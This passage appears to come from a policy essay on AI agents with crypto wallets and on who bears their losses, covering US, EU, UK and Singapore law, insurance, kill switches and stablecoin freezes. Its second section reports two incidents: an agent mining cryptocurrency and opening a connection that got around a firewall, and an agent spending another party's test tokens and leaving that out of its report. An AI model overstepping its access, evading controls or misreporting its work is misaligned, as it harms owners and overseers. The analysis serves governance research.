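The argument applies to an agent that plans well and will do whatever helps it reach its goal, but it doesn't show how often trained language models behave that way. Claudius neglected profit even when making a profit was its job. Many tasks also need very little money, and an agent looking for one court record would only delay the job by stopping to earn more.

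### Two agents that took what nobody had given them

Researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba reported in *Let It Flow* (2025) that an agent they were training had used their graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency. They found out when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected an outside attack or a faulty network setting, but then compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Mining was neither part of the agent's tasks nor needed to complete them. The agent had also connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic.

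The basic facts are credible because this is a first-hand account, but the motive is less clear. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, yet nothing in its account suggests that the agent had a use for the money. It also doesn't give the amount mined or identify the wallet that would have received it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* stresses that the agent made no conscious decision to mine, but for the theory it matters only whether the agent mined in order to do something else with the proceeds. The agent may just have repeated commands from its training text, since mining programs are common on hacked servers.

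The OpenAI agent that paid fees on an Ethereum test network from someone else's wallet is a better fit, because it needed the money for its task. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the agent found 362 addresses it could get into, one of which held enough tokens. It asked itself whether using the tokens was ethical, then decided they were abandoned and worthless. It left the source of the money out of its final report. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that OpenAI discovered the incident 91 days later. Both articles rely on OpenAI's own incident report, which no outsider seems to have checked.

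That agent took money to pay an immediate bill and didn't build up a reserve. There seems to be no published case of an agent accumulating funds, without instructions, for a later purpose of its own.

### Who answers for a loss today

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an AI system isn't a legal person under US law, so it can't own property or be liable, and a court has to look for a person or company behind it. The article draws on an analysis by the lawyer David Hoppe, who writes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026) that the danger lies in wallets that can move money but can't be held responsible for what they do. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court took a similar view of hacking law, that an AI agent can't violate it but the person using the agent might.

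An owner is usually bound by what her agent buys. A US law from 2000, the E-SIGN Act, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" if their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. If the agent agrees to pay the court-records service fifty dollars, the owner will normally have to pay, unless perhaps the seller knew it was a mistake.

In 2020, Singapore's highest court considered a pricing mistake in which a trading program had sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The judges asked what the programmer had known, and found that the exchange had been wrong to cancel the sales. They could consider the programmer's knowledge because the program followed fixed rules, but nobody decides in advance what price a language model will accept.

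Operators and developers often try to pass the loss on. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes terms that make a large AI provider's business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Hill (2026) reports in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* that a New York enforcement attorney warned such terms might not fully protect the maker of an agent that mishandles users' money, because consumers could sue over a defective product. Such suits are difficult because US courts generally don't allow product-liability claims for purely financial losses.

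Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. In October 2026, two US senators announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability if the agents hack someone.

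Guidance issued in 2013 by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, covers who must register, keep records and report suspicious activity when dealing in virtual currency, but not who repays a victim. These duties generally apply to "exchangers", who are in the business of exchanging virtual currency for other money, and "administrators", who are in the business of issuing and redeeming it. They don't apply to "users", who obtain it to buy goods or services. An owner whose agent buys data with USDC is a user, but she might become an exchanger if the agent started exchanging virtual currency for strangers as a business.

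Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, when a decentralised application transmits money, money-transmission rules can apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. The guidance doesn't explain how to register an application. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is when an agent pays for, deploys and runs a service by itself. Courts may look for people who kept the service running. In 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, even though smart contracts did the mixing.

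EU law doesn't settle who pays when an agent empties a wallet. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely economic loss. An owner whose agent gave away her savings would probably have to rely on national contract or negligence law.

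In the UK, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that digital tokens can be property. English courts had already treated them that way, and in 2019 a judge froze bitcoin from a ransom payment although nobody knew who the blackmailers were. A victim can therefore ask a court to freeze stolen tokens before identifying the person or AI agent that took them.

Someone harmed by an agent may never find anyone to sue. Qu and colleagues point out that once an agent has copied and changed itself many times, it is hard to connect the harm to the person who first released it.

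### Registering and insuring operators

If every agent with a wallet needed a registered operator, victims would know whom to sue. *AESP* (2026) describes a technical version of this requirement, in which agents make payments on their own but stay cryptographically bound to limits that a particular person has set.

Only honest operators would register, so the rule would work better if hosting companies and x402 facilitators had to turn away unregistered agents. Many sellers rely on the same few facilitators, so a regulator would have few companies to supervise. An agent could still pay a seller directly. Registering might also be more trouble than it is worth for a hobbyist whose agent spends a few dollars a month.

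Identifying the operator doesn't help a victim much if the operator has no money, which is the argument for compulsory insurance. Britain's law on self-driving cars, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, offers a model. The insurer compensates the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a similar scheme for agents, victims wouldn't have to prove whether the prompt, the model or the wallet had failed. Insurers could also refuse to cover agents without spending limits.

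Shared flaws make this insurance hard to sell. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents for $10,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $1 million a year, and a premium of $100 per agent covers the claims. If one shared flaw causes all the losses, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $100 million in a single year. Some insurers are already wary of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

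### Stopping contracts and freezing money

Marino and Juels recommend research on kill switches for smart contracts that agents create. A kill switch would let someone shut down a pyramid scheme as soon as victims complained. The EU's Data Act already requires a way to stop smart contracts, but only those that carry out data-sharing agreements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping this requirement.

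An agent that wants to defraud people can leave out the switch, so the switch is mainly a safeguard against mistakes. An attacker might also steal it, and a dishonest buyer might use it to avoid paying for finished work. A switch that blocks new deposits but allows withdrawals would be safer, though it wouldn't stop a thief from withdrawing money already deposited.

A stablecoin issuer or exchange can freeze an agent's money without the agent's cooperation and without knowing who runs it. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Freezing is probably the most useful measure against today's agents, which mostly hold USDC.

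A freeze would work less well against an agent that expected it and held ether. An agent that paid for its hosting in cryptocurrency might never need to use an exchange to get dollars. Freezes can also hit innocent people who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens. Marino and Juels suggest asking for proof of human approval when a payment looks unusual, which would catch some mistakes before they became losses, but they warn that an agent might persuade people to approve its payments without thinking.

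### Suing the agent itself

Qu and colleagues consider giving independent agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's. Victims could then sue the agent, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. This would be most useful if an agent had outlived its creator and still held, say, $100,000, because the victims would have a defendant with money.

People could use an agent's legal personality to avoid liability. An operator could put $1,000 in an agent's wallet, let it take million-dollar risks, keep the profits and tell the victims to sue the agent. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep the people who enable or benefit from an agent liable as well. That closes the loophole, but legal personality then adds little whenever those people can be found. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons",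 but in 2020 it said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

Courts can sometimes seize money without a defendant, because American law lets the government sue property itself. The government did this in 2020 in *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, over coins linked to the Silk Road drug market. It got those coins because the hacker who controlled them had agreed to give them up. If only an agent had the key to the coins, a court would need the agent to agree to give them up.
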